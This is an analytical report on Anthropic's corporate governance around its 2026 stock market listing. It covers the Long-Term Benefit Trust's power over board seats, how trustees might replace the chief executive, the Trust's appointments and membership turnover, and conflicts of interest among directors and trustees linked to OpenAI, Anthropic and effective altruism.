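Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thought the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The Trust's authority did shrink, from filling three of five seats alone to filling three of seven. Whether Anthropic's governance fundamentally changed depends on what one expects the trustees to do. The committee's consent may rarely matter in their usual work of finding good directors, but it could decide the outcome of a serious dispute with the founders.

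### What became of the supermajority provision

The old thresholds had to change because they depended on groups such as the Series A preferred stockholders. Companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public, and Anthropic's new structure divides its common stock differently.

After a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust. Employees presumably get their share of this power from Class E stock, which carries votes only on special matters. The number of Class E votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

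This changes who could defeat the trustees. In 2023 the obvious danger was that investors would side with the founders against the trustees to protect their profits. Under the new arrangement the founders need the support of their own staff. Employees understand Anthropic's technology better than most investors and may care more about its mission, so they might defend the Trust against reckless founders. But they also work for those founders, and at OpenAI almost all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

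Linking votes to charitable pledges reduces one motive for siding with management, because a rise in the price of pledged shares benefits the charity rather than the employee. But the employees with the most votes will usually be those with large holdings, and many of them may also own unpledged shares. The strength of the Trust's protection therefore depends on the majority required and on whether employees would vote independently of the founders.

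The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist, or that someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission gains control of it. In the second case, directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose, KSL reported. Those provisions would not replace the trustees' judgment, since people with very different priorities can claim to be developing AI for humanity's benefit.

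### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly; the board has to do it. If the trustees decided that he was taking unacceptable risks and should be replaced, they would need four board votes, assuming all seven seats are filled and the board decides by simple majority.

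If Amodei recused himself because of his conflict of interest, the directors seeking to remove him would still need four of the six remaining votes. A 3–3 tie would leave him in his job.

They would probably proceed in this order:

1. **Agree among themselves.** The five trustees cast the Class T vote as a unit. If a simple majority decides, three must agree, but the rules for their votes are not public.
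2. **Talk to the current directors.** If the three directors chosen by the Trust and the seventh director all agree, the board can dismiss Amodei without replacing anyone.
3. **Replace directors who refuse.** The trustees can remove any of their own three directors and elect people who share their concern. This gives them at most three dependable votes.
4. **Find the fourth vote.** They can persuade the seventh director or one of the three directors elected by other stockholders. Otherwise they must ask the nominating committee to let them replace the seventh director.

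The fourth step is the hardest. The committee would have to consent to the removal and then to the new director. Daniela Amodei would take part in a decision that could lead to her brother losing his job, unless she withdrew. Even without her, a committee controlled by the founders would have little reason to help the trustees against a fellow founder.

Persuading a director elected by the other stockholders might be no easier, since four founders could vote to replace that director at the next election. Waiting for that election would not help the trustees either, because Founder LLC would have 50.1% of the vote.

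In the third step, the trustees would also need to have replacements ready on the day they removed their three directors. Otherwise, the board would temporarily consist of four people the trustees had not chosen on their own.

The trustees could act quickly if the necessary directors already agreed with them. A board can dismiss a chief executive at one meeting, as OpenAI's did. Replacing three directors would take much longer, because few people both have the experience to oversee a company worth more than $1 trillion and would accept the job during such a fight. The eight-month delay in announcing the Trust's first director suggests that the search could take months, though trustees facing an emergency would presumably work faster. If the committee refused consent, the trustees could not count on getting a fourth vote by any particular date.

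A long search would give Amodei time to respond. The trustees must consult the company on certain key matters. It is unclear whether these include the election of directors, but removing three of them could hardly stay secret. The founders could use the time to reassure customers, win over the seventh director or ask employees to help overrule the Trust. OpenAI's four directors avoided this problem by acting in secret, but they had no public case ready when the staff revolted.

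New directors might also disagree with the trustees who appointed them, and the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. After seeing Anthropic's safety evidence for themselves, the directors might decide that Amodei should stay.

The trustees are much more likely to succeed if the founders disagree with one another than if all seven oppose the Trust. If four of the other five founders also wanted a new chief executive, for example, they would control Founder LLC's vote, so they could support the Trust and elect directors who agree with it.

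Trustees who want to stop the release of a dangerous model also need four directors to vote for a delay. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they cannot halt a release themselves. They can warn the directors, ask for evidence and threaten to replace three of them. Anthropic intended this arrangement. It said in 2023 that the board would make the most important decisions about powerful AI, and that accountability to the Trust would give directors a reason to weigh the public interest.

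That influence could be considerable even if the trustees never remove anyone. Directors who owe their seats to the Trust are likely to listen to it, and executives may prefer a short delay to a public argument. Gadinis also expected the listing to make Anthropic more open, because investors would ask more questions and the company would want their trust. Better public information would help the trustees notice problems, although investors are more likely to ask about revenue than about an internal experiment that has gone wrong.

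### After the founders leave

The founders' 50.1% vote is temporary. Once most of them have left, the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares will disappear. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Outside stockholders will be able to vote on only some directors each year, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Most large American companies now elect every director annually.

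The Trust would thus be strongest after its designers had left. That may suit founders who trust their own judgment more than their successors'. But Anthropic's leaders have said that extremely powerful AI could arrive within a few years, and the founders may still control the company when it does. If so, the trustees would face their most important decisions while still needing someone else's consent for a fourth seat.

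## Whom has the Trust appointed, and how has its own membership changed?

The Trust has appointed four directors to Anthropic's board: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. None of them has a documented tie to effective altruism or a background in AI safety research. The trustees filled the first three seats eight to fifteen months after gaining the right to do so. Meanwhile, four of the Trust's five founding members left, and by late 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only trustee with a documented tie to effective altruism.

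### The four directors

| Director | Announced | Experience | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | 29 May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company | Experience of building technology companies and serving business customers |
| Reed Hastings | 28 May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix and its chief executive for over 25 years | Leadership, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society |
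| Chris Liddell | 13 February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term | Judgment in technology, public service and governance |
| Vas Narasimhan | 14 April 2026 | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Experience of bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry |

Plushcap (2024) dates Kreps's appointment to 29 May, when Anthropic was selling more to businesses. Anthropic gave mostly commercial reasons for the choice, saying that his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software would help it build products for large customers. Daniela Amodei also praised his commitment to developing AI responsibly. The commercial emphasis is surprising for the first director chosen by the Trust, which is meant to counterbalance commercial pressure, but companies write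 such announcements partly for customers and investors, and the trustees may have had other reasons.

The reasons given for appointing Hastings a year later, in *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors* (2025), had more to do with the public interest. He had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. According to Anthropic, he also funds charter schools for low-income American families and supports farmers in East Africa. His support for these farmers is not a tie to effective altruism, although many effective altruists also give to reduce poverty in the region.

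Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He lacks a computing background, but drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they can sell it, so his experience is relevant to deciding whether to release an AI model that could be dangerous.

Trustees with ties to effective altruism did not fill the board with people from the movement. At least two trustees with such ties, Shah and Robinson, helped choose Hastings, a technology executive from outside it. Muehlhauser, the only director who specialised in AI governance, left when Kreps joined, and none of the Trust's four appointees has comparable expertise.

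### Who elected Liddell?

Anthropic said that the Trust had appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Anthropic (2026) did not specify whether stockholders or the Trust had elected Liddell, and wrote only that both elect the board.

When Narasimhan was appointed two months later, Anthropic named all seven directors and said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority, which takes at least four. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi had joined before the Trust could elect anyone, so the four must be Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell. The only alternative is that the Trust had taken over one of those three seats and re-elected the person in it, and there is no sign of that.

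Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, the month Liddell joined.

### How late were the appointments?

The table compares the appointments with the dates on which the Trust gained the right to make them.

| Seat | Right to elect from | First director | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023 | Kreps | 8 months |
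| Second | July 2024 | Hastings | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Liddell | 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Narasimhan | 2 months |

The delays mattered most in late 2024, when anyone relying on the Trust to restrain the company was relying on a power it had not fully used. By then the Trust could have elected a majority of a five-member board, but it had chosen only one of the four directors in office.

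One critic, who had just publicly questioned the Trust's power, was about 75% confident that Kreps's appointment was behind schedule and that Anthropic timed the announcement to avoid bad publicity. The critic guessed that the appointment itself had been in preparation for some time.

Anthropic did not mention the schedule in any of its four announcements of directors. Its best defence is that it promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Narasimhan's appointment fulfilled that promise more than a year early, although the Trust had gained the right to a majority well before the deadline.

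From April 2024 until Fontaine joined in 2025, the Trust also had only three members, all with demanding jobs elsewhere. Finding a suitable director, consulting Anthropic and persuading the candidate to accept could easily take them most of a year.

The third seat was probably delayed for a different reason. After Hastings joined in May 2025, the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings filled all five seats. To add a third director of its own, the Trust would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis to leave. Expanding the board to seven made room for Liddell and Narasimhan without any of those three leaving. This explanation is inferred from the number of seats, and it does not explain the delays before May 2025.

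The majority was also short-lived, because one of the Trust's appointees resigned within six weeks. KSL reports that after Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, Hastings was the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan sat on the board's safety and risk committee. By elimination, the director who resigned was probably Kreps. It is unclear whether the trustees have replaced him. If they have not, they entered the stock market listing without the majority they had a right to.

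### The trustees who left

Matheny and Christiano left within a year of the Trust's launch. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano stepped down the month he joined the US AI Safety Institute, where testing advanced models for the government would have conflicted with being a trustee of a company that made them.

It is less clear why Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026. Anthropic said they had "concluded their terms", but according to Zinner, trustees can be re-elected without limit. So either they did not want another year or their fellow trustees did not re-elect them.

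Both praised the company when they left. Robinson wrote that he had been impressed by how well Anthropic's commitment to safety and the public benefit had lasted as it grew, and Bahl admired how seriously its leaders treated these questions. Their statements make an open quarrel less likely but do not rule out a private disagreement, since people rarely criticise a company in its own announcement.

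Cuéllar joined the Trust as Bahl and Robinson left. At the time, he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer. He stayed for less than seven months, giving up his seat on 4 August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He manages its relations with governments and reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

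Cuéllar's move raises a question about the trustees' independence, because a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The ban on owning Anthropic shares doesn't remove that incentive. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was considering the job while he made decisions as a trustee. A waiting period between the two roles would have reduced the concern.

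### The trustees who joined

The trustees have appointed four new members, each with a different specialism.

Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic connected his appointment to AI's growing effect on national security, and Dario Amodei said the appointment would strengthen the Trust's ability to guide decisions that affect the global balance of power.

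Cuéllar brought expertise in law and international affairs and had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI. Business Standard reports that a study he co-led informed SB 53, a state law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and serious incidents. Of the four later trustees, he had the most direct experience with AI regulation, and he is the only one who has left.

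Bernanke joined in July 2026. He led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and economic collapse. Anthropic wanted his help in understanding how AI is changing the economy.

Stubbs, who joined in October, is best known for helping to discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Kahn reports that Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model gives different answers to the same question. Judging a safety test involves similar problems, so he may be more useful to the Trust than his background in physics suggests.

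| Date | Trustees | Trustees with documented ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson, Shah | Christiano, Robinson, Shah |
| May 2024 | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Robinson, Shah |
| End of 2025 | Bahl, Fontaine, Robinson, Shah | Robinson, Shah |
| February 2026 | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Shah |
| End of July 2026 | Bernanke, Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | Shah |
| November 2026 | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah, Stubbs | Shah |

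The number of trustees with effective altruism ties fell from three of five to one of four. Excluding Shah, whose tie is his former job at GiveWell, it fell from two to zero. These figures don't count grants to a trustee's employer as ties.

Zinner notes that the fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. Judging by the announced appointments, the Trust has not had five members at once since Matheny left in December 2023.

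Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating committee. With four trustees in office, a two–two split would leave the seat vacant.

### Why the membership changed

Of the possible reasons trustees left, conflicts with other jobs have the most direct evidence, and they account for three of the five departures. Matheny left because of such a conflict, Christiano almost certainly did too, and Cuéllar could not have overseen Anthropic while working for its president. One of these three was among the two trustees with the clearest ties to effective altruism, but left for a reason unrelated to the movement.

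The need for new expertise explains the choice of new trustees. Anthropic gave a specific reason for each appointment, and the reasons match problems the company faced. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses, and the Trump administration temporarily banned the company from selling two of its most capable models to foreigners, according to Business Standard. Trustees who understood security policy and government were useful then, although Fontaine joined before either event.

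A desire for new expertise does not explain why Bahl and Robinson had to leave. The Trust had four members and an empty seat in January 2026, so it could have added Cuéllar and kept them both, which would have given it a wider range of knowledge. Their departure instead reduced it to three members.

Ordinary turnover is the simplest explanation for those two departures. Both trustees had held full-time jobs alongside the role since the Trust began, and they left together at the end of a term. Anthropic's wording is consistent with this but isn't strong evidence for it, because a company would probably use the same words for a trustee whose colleagues had declined to re-elect them.

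Some observers may suspect that Anthropic or the trustees wanted distance from effective altruism before the company went public. The changes in membership are consistent with this. Robinson, who ran the movement's central charity, left without a detailed explanation, and none of the four people appointed since 2023 has a known post in the movement. A company seeking money from ordinary investors and contracts from a Republican administration could have found the association inconvenient. Distance might also have suited the movement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on its forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people about their commitments and lobbying to weaken AI regulation.

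But no trustee or executive is known to have said that Robinson left because of a wish for distance from effective altruism, and several facts count against that explanation. He remained a trustee for more than two years after OpenAI's crisis made effective altruism controversial, the obvious time to replace him. Bahl, who has no confirmed tie, left on the same day. Shah still chairs the Trust. Anthropic also named Robinson's employer when it announced his departure, an odd choice if it was trying to play down the connection. A wish for distance may have made the trustees less inclined to keep Robinson, but turnover explains both his departure and Bahl's.

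### Influence beyond appointments

The trustees also advise Anthropic's board and executives on what Anthropic calls "critical decisions", especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 Anthropic said it hoped the Trust would, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by foreign governments, instead of focusing entirely on reaching the market first.

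The Trust most visibly affects safety through the directors it appoints. As of October 2026, it had appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Liddell and Narasimhan, which gives the trustees a natural way to raise concerns. But Liddell and Narasimhan depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for technical analysis, and the Trust has had no AI alignment specialist since Christiano left.

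People from other fields can still notice what insiders miss. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, warned of a Silicon Valley echo chamber whose members sincerely believe their work benefits humanity. She said someone immersed in it might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. A former central banker and an astrophysicist are less likely than another technology executive to share those assumptions, but also less likely to recognize when a technical answer is evasive.

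Besides giving general advice, Bernanke will contribute to Anthropic's economic research. The work should teach him a lot about the company, but it also makes him something of a colleague to the people he helps oversee, and it is harder to criticise a project after working on it.

There is no public record of what advice the trustees have given or whether Anthropic followed it. For example, Fontaine and Cuéllar were both well placed to help in the dispute with the Pentagon, but Business Standard mentions the Trust only because Cuéllar was leaving it. The trustees may have greatly influenced the company's position or not influenced it at all.

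The same uncertainty applies to a decision about the trustees' own power. The final structure requires the nominating committee's consent for the Trust's fourth director. Under the earlier rules, adding that requirement needed either the trustees' agreement or the approval of a large majority of stockholders. It seems more likely that the trustees agreed, since no dispute became public. If they did, they accepted a limit on their ability to replace a majority of the board, possibly in return for something else in the new structure. Their reasons would show more about how they see their job than any of the appointment announcements do.

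The trustees' influence may be hard to see even when it is strong. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. If the trustees persuaded executives to postpone a model, outsiders might learn of the delay but not who asked for it.

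## Did these directors and trustees have conflicts of interest between the two companies?

Holden Karnofsky had the most serious conflict. For most of 2021 he was a director of OpenAI while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was building Anthropic, and there is no public record that he recused himself from any decision. Luke Muehlhauser represented a group of Anthropic investors that included his employer's main donor. Zachary Robinson helped oversee Anthropic while running a charity that might receive donations from its staff. Helen Toner had no known stake in Anthropic when OpenAI's board discussed merging with it. No published evidence shows that any of these relationships changed a decision, but most of the decisions were confidential.

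### Which conflicts the law recognises

Anthropic and the charity that controls OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Their directors owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the corporation's interests and purpose ahead of their own. Anthropic's trustees owe a similar duty to the Trust's purpose. A person has a conflict of interest when another interest or loyalty could affect their judgment on a particular decision, even if they never act on it.

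| Kind of conflict | Example | How courts usually treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | A director owns shares in a company that wants to merge with theirs | A conflict if the amount matters to the director |
| Family | A director's wife runs a competitor | A conflict on decisions that could help or hurt the competitor |
| Employment | A director also works for the other side in a deal | A conflict, because the director owes loyalty to both; a past job usually isn't one |
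| Shared outlook | A director admires a competitor's approach to safety | Not a conflict by itself |

A director with a conflict can usually disclose it and leave the decision to colleagues who don't have one, which works well for a single contract. But if a director's spouse runs a competitor, almost any decision about research, hiring or fundraising affects the competition between the two companies, so resignation is often the only practical solution.

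Shared beliefs are different because every director has beliefs, and a charity needs directors who believe in its purpose. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" and gave this as a reason for its grant. People who agree may still question each other too little. Recusal cannot solve that, so the board's only remedy is to add people who think differently.

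American antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two large competing companies at once. None of the nine people with possible effective altruism ties held seats at OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. Paul Christiano served at both, but he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board more than two years after leaving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Karnofsky and the 2017 grant

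When Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with two OpenAI researchers. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so both organisations knew about the relationships.

OpenAI was a charity without shares, so nobody could make money from a rise in its value. The two researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, stood to benefit from a better-funded employer, and Karnofsky gained a board seat. Daniela Amodei did not yet work there and joined in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Who Is Daniela Amodei?*

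A bigger problem was the role of the technical advisors who helped Open Philanthropy choose OpenAI. Two of its advisors, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had stayed out of the discussions.

It also did not mention any recusal by Karnofsky. Someone else may have investigated the grant, since the page refers separately to Karnofsky and to an unnamed "grant investigator". But Karnofsky led the organisation, so an investigator on its staff would not have been fully independent of him.

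Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, decision-makers consider relationships before approving any grant or investment. A critic wrote in *Does Open Philanthropy have a public document*, a post on an effective altruism forum, that some other foundations require employees with conflicts to withdraw, but that Open Philanthropy does not. The rules apparently allowed Karnofsky to take part in the final decision, though this does not prove that he did.

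In August 2017, five months after publishing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing relationships in public. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures, because it thought some had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of its staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important for understanding a grant.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish a junior employee's friendships, but a weaker reason not to publish that the head of a grantmaker has family at an organisation it funds. The change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Karnofsky's relationships affected later grants.

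### Karnofsky's conflict grew after he joined the board

The same critic pointed out that both Amodeis became vice presidents at OpenAI after it received the grant. The timing is weak evidence of favouritism. Dario Amodei was already respected enough to advise Open Philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei had run people operations and had managed teams during the development of GPT-2, an early language model. Nothing shows that Karnofsky proposed or approved either promotion.

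Daniela Amodei's new job did create a more direct conflict, because she became vice president of safety and policy. If Karnofsky still shared oversight of safety and governance with one other director, he was helping supervise a department led by his partner. The other director could have taken over his share, but there is no public record of whether this happened.

The conflict became much worse when the Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020. They and five colleagues founded Anthropic in January 2021, according to International Business Times. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until that autumn, with access to its confidential information while his wife and brother-in-law were building a company that would compete with it. Anthropic had no product on sale yet, which may have made the problem seem less urgent, but the two companies already needed the same researchers and computing power.

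Courts would normally treat a marriage like Karnofsky's as a conflict on any decision that could affect Anthropic. OpenAI's other directors must have known about it, since the engagement had been public since 2017 and the Amodeis were former OpenAI executives. Karnofsky may have left meetings or not received certain documents, but neither OpenAI nor Open Philanthropy published any such arrangement. There is also no evidence that he passed on information or voted to help Anthropic.

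He never publicly linked his departure to Anthropic, as far as the published accounts show. But Anthropic's founding is the most plausible reason, because his conflict of interest could only grow as the company did. He may instead have stepped down because he had served longer than the grant was due to last.

He also recommended Toner as his replacement while married to a competitor's president. The other directors made the final decision, but they could have asked someone without that connection to lead the search.

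### Karnofsky's job at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic did not announce the appointment, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he had updated his LinkedIn profile (*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, 2025). He was a "member of technical staff" and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

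Karnofsky reported to Kaplan rather than to his wife, which reduced the conflict of interest. But Kaplan co-founded the company with her, and colleagues who disagreed with Karnofsky about safety would have known that he was married to its president, who also chairs the board.

Anthropic's listing documents showed about 241 million shares under Daniela Amodei's name, including a small number of stock options and restricted stock units held by her spouse, Karnofsky. At the initial price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. If a strict safety rule delayed an important model, the share price could fall, and a 1% drop would cost the couple about $200 million, more than Karnofsky could earn in a lifetime of salary.

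Most Anthropic employees have a version of this conflict because they own equity. A catastrophe caused by an Anthropic model would also destroy much of the couple's wealth, so moving faster is not always in their financial interest. The conflict is strongest when a risk is unlikely or distant and a delay would be expensive now. Separate reviewers who own no shares would be a better safeguard than a different manager. There is no public evidence that Karnofsky weakened a safety rule to protect the family's holdings.

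### Moskovitz's shares and Muehlhauser's seat

Dustin Moskovitz, who is Open Philanthropy's main donor with his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic's seed round and in its $124 million Series A round of 2021. The size of his stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that he invested between $20 million and $50 million and owned between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $350 billion in January 2026, a stake of that size would have been worth roughly $3 billion to $9 billion.

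The upper estimate is three times the lower one, so neither is a reliable measure of his wealth. But even the lower one is far more than the $351 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety and security in 2025. The stake may be worth much more now, because Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market.

Longterm Wiki also reports that Moskovitz moved $500 million of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. If its estimates are right, this was at most about a sixth of his stake. He no longer profits personally from the part he moved, but the nonprofit will have more money to give away if Anthropic's share price rises.

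Giving shares to a charity also does not necessarily give the charity's leaders the right to vote them. Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Nothing connects Moskovitz's nonprofit to this arrangement.

Muehlhauser represented Anthropic's Series A investors on its board, and those investors included Moskovitz, the main funder of Muehlhauser's employer.

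Start-up investors often elect someone who works for them, so the arrangement was not unusual. Such a director must act for the whole company, not only for those investors. Razavi was in a similar position. Muehlhauser's case differed because his other job was funding AI policy groups, and those grants could raise or lower the value of Moskovitz's shares.

No published record shows that Muehlhauser recused himself from anything at either organisation before he resigned over this conflict in 2024. There is also no evidence that he chose a grant to help Anthropic, or that Moskovitz asked him to. Moskovitz and his wife have given away billions of dollars, which makes it less plausible that they want personal profit, but donors who expect to give the money away can still want the shares to rise in value.

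### Jaan Tallinn and FTX

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's Series A round. He was never a director of OpenAI or Anthropic, so he owed neither company a director's duty of loyalty. There is no reliable public figure for his stake in Anthropic.

The Series A investors elected Muehlhauser, and they could also block one of the two ways stockholders could change the Trust without its consent. The other way was a vote of all the voting stock together, which Tallinn and Moskovitz had no known ability to stop.

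FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism and funded work on AI risk. FTX collapsed in 2022. Mathews and Goldman report that its stake was sold for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers.

FTX does not appear to have had a representative on Anthropic's board, since Muehlhauser and Razavi held the two investor seats in July 2023. A company that relies on investors to protect its mission also risks their shares passing to people with other goals. When FTX failed, its Anthropic shares passed to people whose job was to recover as much money as possible for its creditors, regardless of what Bankman-Fried had believed about AI.

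### The proposed merger with Anthropic

The connections between the companies mattered most the weekend after Altman's dismissal, when OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Dario Amodei would probably have led the combined organisation, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He and his sister stood to gain control of OpenAI, which they had left. Anthropic's investors, including Moskovitz, might also have gained, depending on the terms.

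The published accounts disagree about how the talks started and why they failed.

| Question | Sutskever's testimony, as reported | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who suggested the merger? | Toner, according to the Marketing AI Institute | Toner disputed his account and denied arranging the call with Anthropic |
| How did Anthropic react? | It was initially excited | Dario Amodei rejected the proposal, according to Observer |
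| Why did the talks end? | Anthropic raised practical obstacles | Observer connects the rejection with Anthropic's wish for an independent research agenda |

Sutskever testified under oath, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend almost two years earlier. Toner's denial was not under oath, though she would know better than he did whether she had arranged the call. Her denial leaves open whether she supported a merger once someone else had raised it. According to news reports from November 2023, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and a possible merger, and he declined both. The reports did not establish which director had the idea.

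The accounts of Anthropic's reaction are easier to reconcile. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's recollection that Anthropic "initially" expressed excitement. Its leaders could have liked the idea and then rejected it after considering the details. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) presents the refusal as a sign of its commitment to independence. Sutskever's explanation is more convincing, because both companies had investors whose agreements would have made a quick merger difficult. Microsoft, for example, may have been able to veto it.

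Toner's possible conflict came mostly from past employment and a shared outlook. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky had recommended her, and she had recently praised Anthropic in her paper on AI companies' safety commitments. Courts would not normally treat any of these as a conflict.

Helen Toner's job at Georgetown is an argument that she had a conflict of interest. The research centre where she worked had started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, owned part of Anthropic. If her salary depended on pleasing him, she would have had a financial reason to favour a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. But she was employed by the university, not Open Philanthropy, and there is no sign that Moskovitz or anyone at Open Philanthropy tried to influence her. Tasha McCauley's connection to Anthropic was even weaker.

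The directors also had reasons unrelated to effective altruism to consider a merger. OpenAI had just lost its chief executive, its president and its head of research. Anthropic's founders had run research and safety at OpenAI and could have taken over quickly. OpenAI had said since 2019 that it might merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race. According to Sutskever, the directors who liked the idea more than he did included Adam D'Angelo, who had no confirmed tie to the movement.

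No director is known to have recused themselves from the merger discussion, and the talks ended before the board had a deal to approve. The talks are poor evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, because Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, opposed the merger.

### Robinson's two jobs

Robinson was both an Anthropic trustee and chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism for almost two years, until January 2026. Neither organisation hid this. The Centre was not a competitor or major supplier of Anthropic, and trustees could not own Anthropic shares. In its listing documents, Anthropic describes the Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees".

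That description covers a trustee's own money better than the interests of a trustee's employer. Anthropic's employees have said they plan to give away billions of dollars, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Many of them care about AI risk, so effective altruism charities are natural candidates for the money. When Robinson left, a co-founder's stake of 1.3% would have been worth about $4.5 billion, and a gift of 1% of that would have been $45 million.

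As head of a charity that hoped for such gifts, Robinson had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff and to want the share price to rise. The Centre also received money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor owned Anthropic shares. Robinson could also have used his vote on the Trust to put people from the effective altruism movement on Anthropic's board.

He does not appear to have done so, since neither Kreps nor Hastings, the two directors appointed while he held both jobs, came from the effective altruism movement. It is harder to tell whether the hope of donations made him less critical of Anthropic, because the trustees' advice is private and neither organisation has published any recusal.

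Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah had a similar problem to Robinson's, because they ran global health charities that could also benefit from gifts by Anthropic's staff. Shah remained a trustee as Anthropic's value rose and the possible donations grew. A ban on employees' donations to trustees' charities would be hard to enforce and might deprive good causes of money. Publishing large gifts would be easier and would let outsiders judge how much a trustee's employer depended on the company.

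The Centre had its own conflict, because people use its online forum to debate whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly. If effective altruists expect large donations from Anthropic's staff, they may criticise the company less than OpenAI or avoid supporting policies that would hurt it. People have posted harsh criticism of Anthropic's leaders on the forum, so there was no general ban on such views, but self-censorship would be much harder to detect.

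Charities have already learned that depending on one company's success can be risky. After FTX collapsed, some recipients of grants from its Future Fund had to return money. One person quoted by Transformer argued that gifts from Anthropic employees would be safer because the employees had earned their shares legitimately. Even if charities didn't have to return those gifts, they would still have a reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

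### How did other OpenAI directors handle conflicts?

Several OpenAI directors without ties to effective altruism had conflicts that were at least as direct as Toner's or Robinson's.

| Director | Competing interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of Inflection AI; partner in a venture capital firm | Left the board in 2023, citing potential conflicts |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink; mother of four of his children | Told the board about the children in 2022 and stayed until 2023 |
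| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a major OpenAI customer | Stayed on the board |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | Financial interest in Helion, a possible energy supplier | Disclosed it and did not vote |

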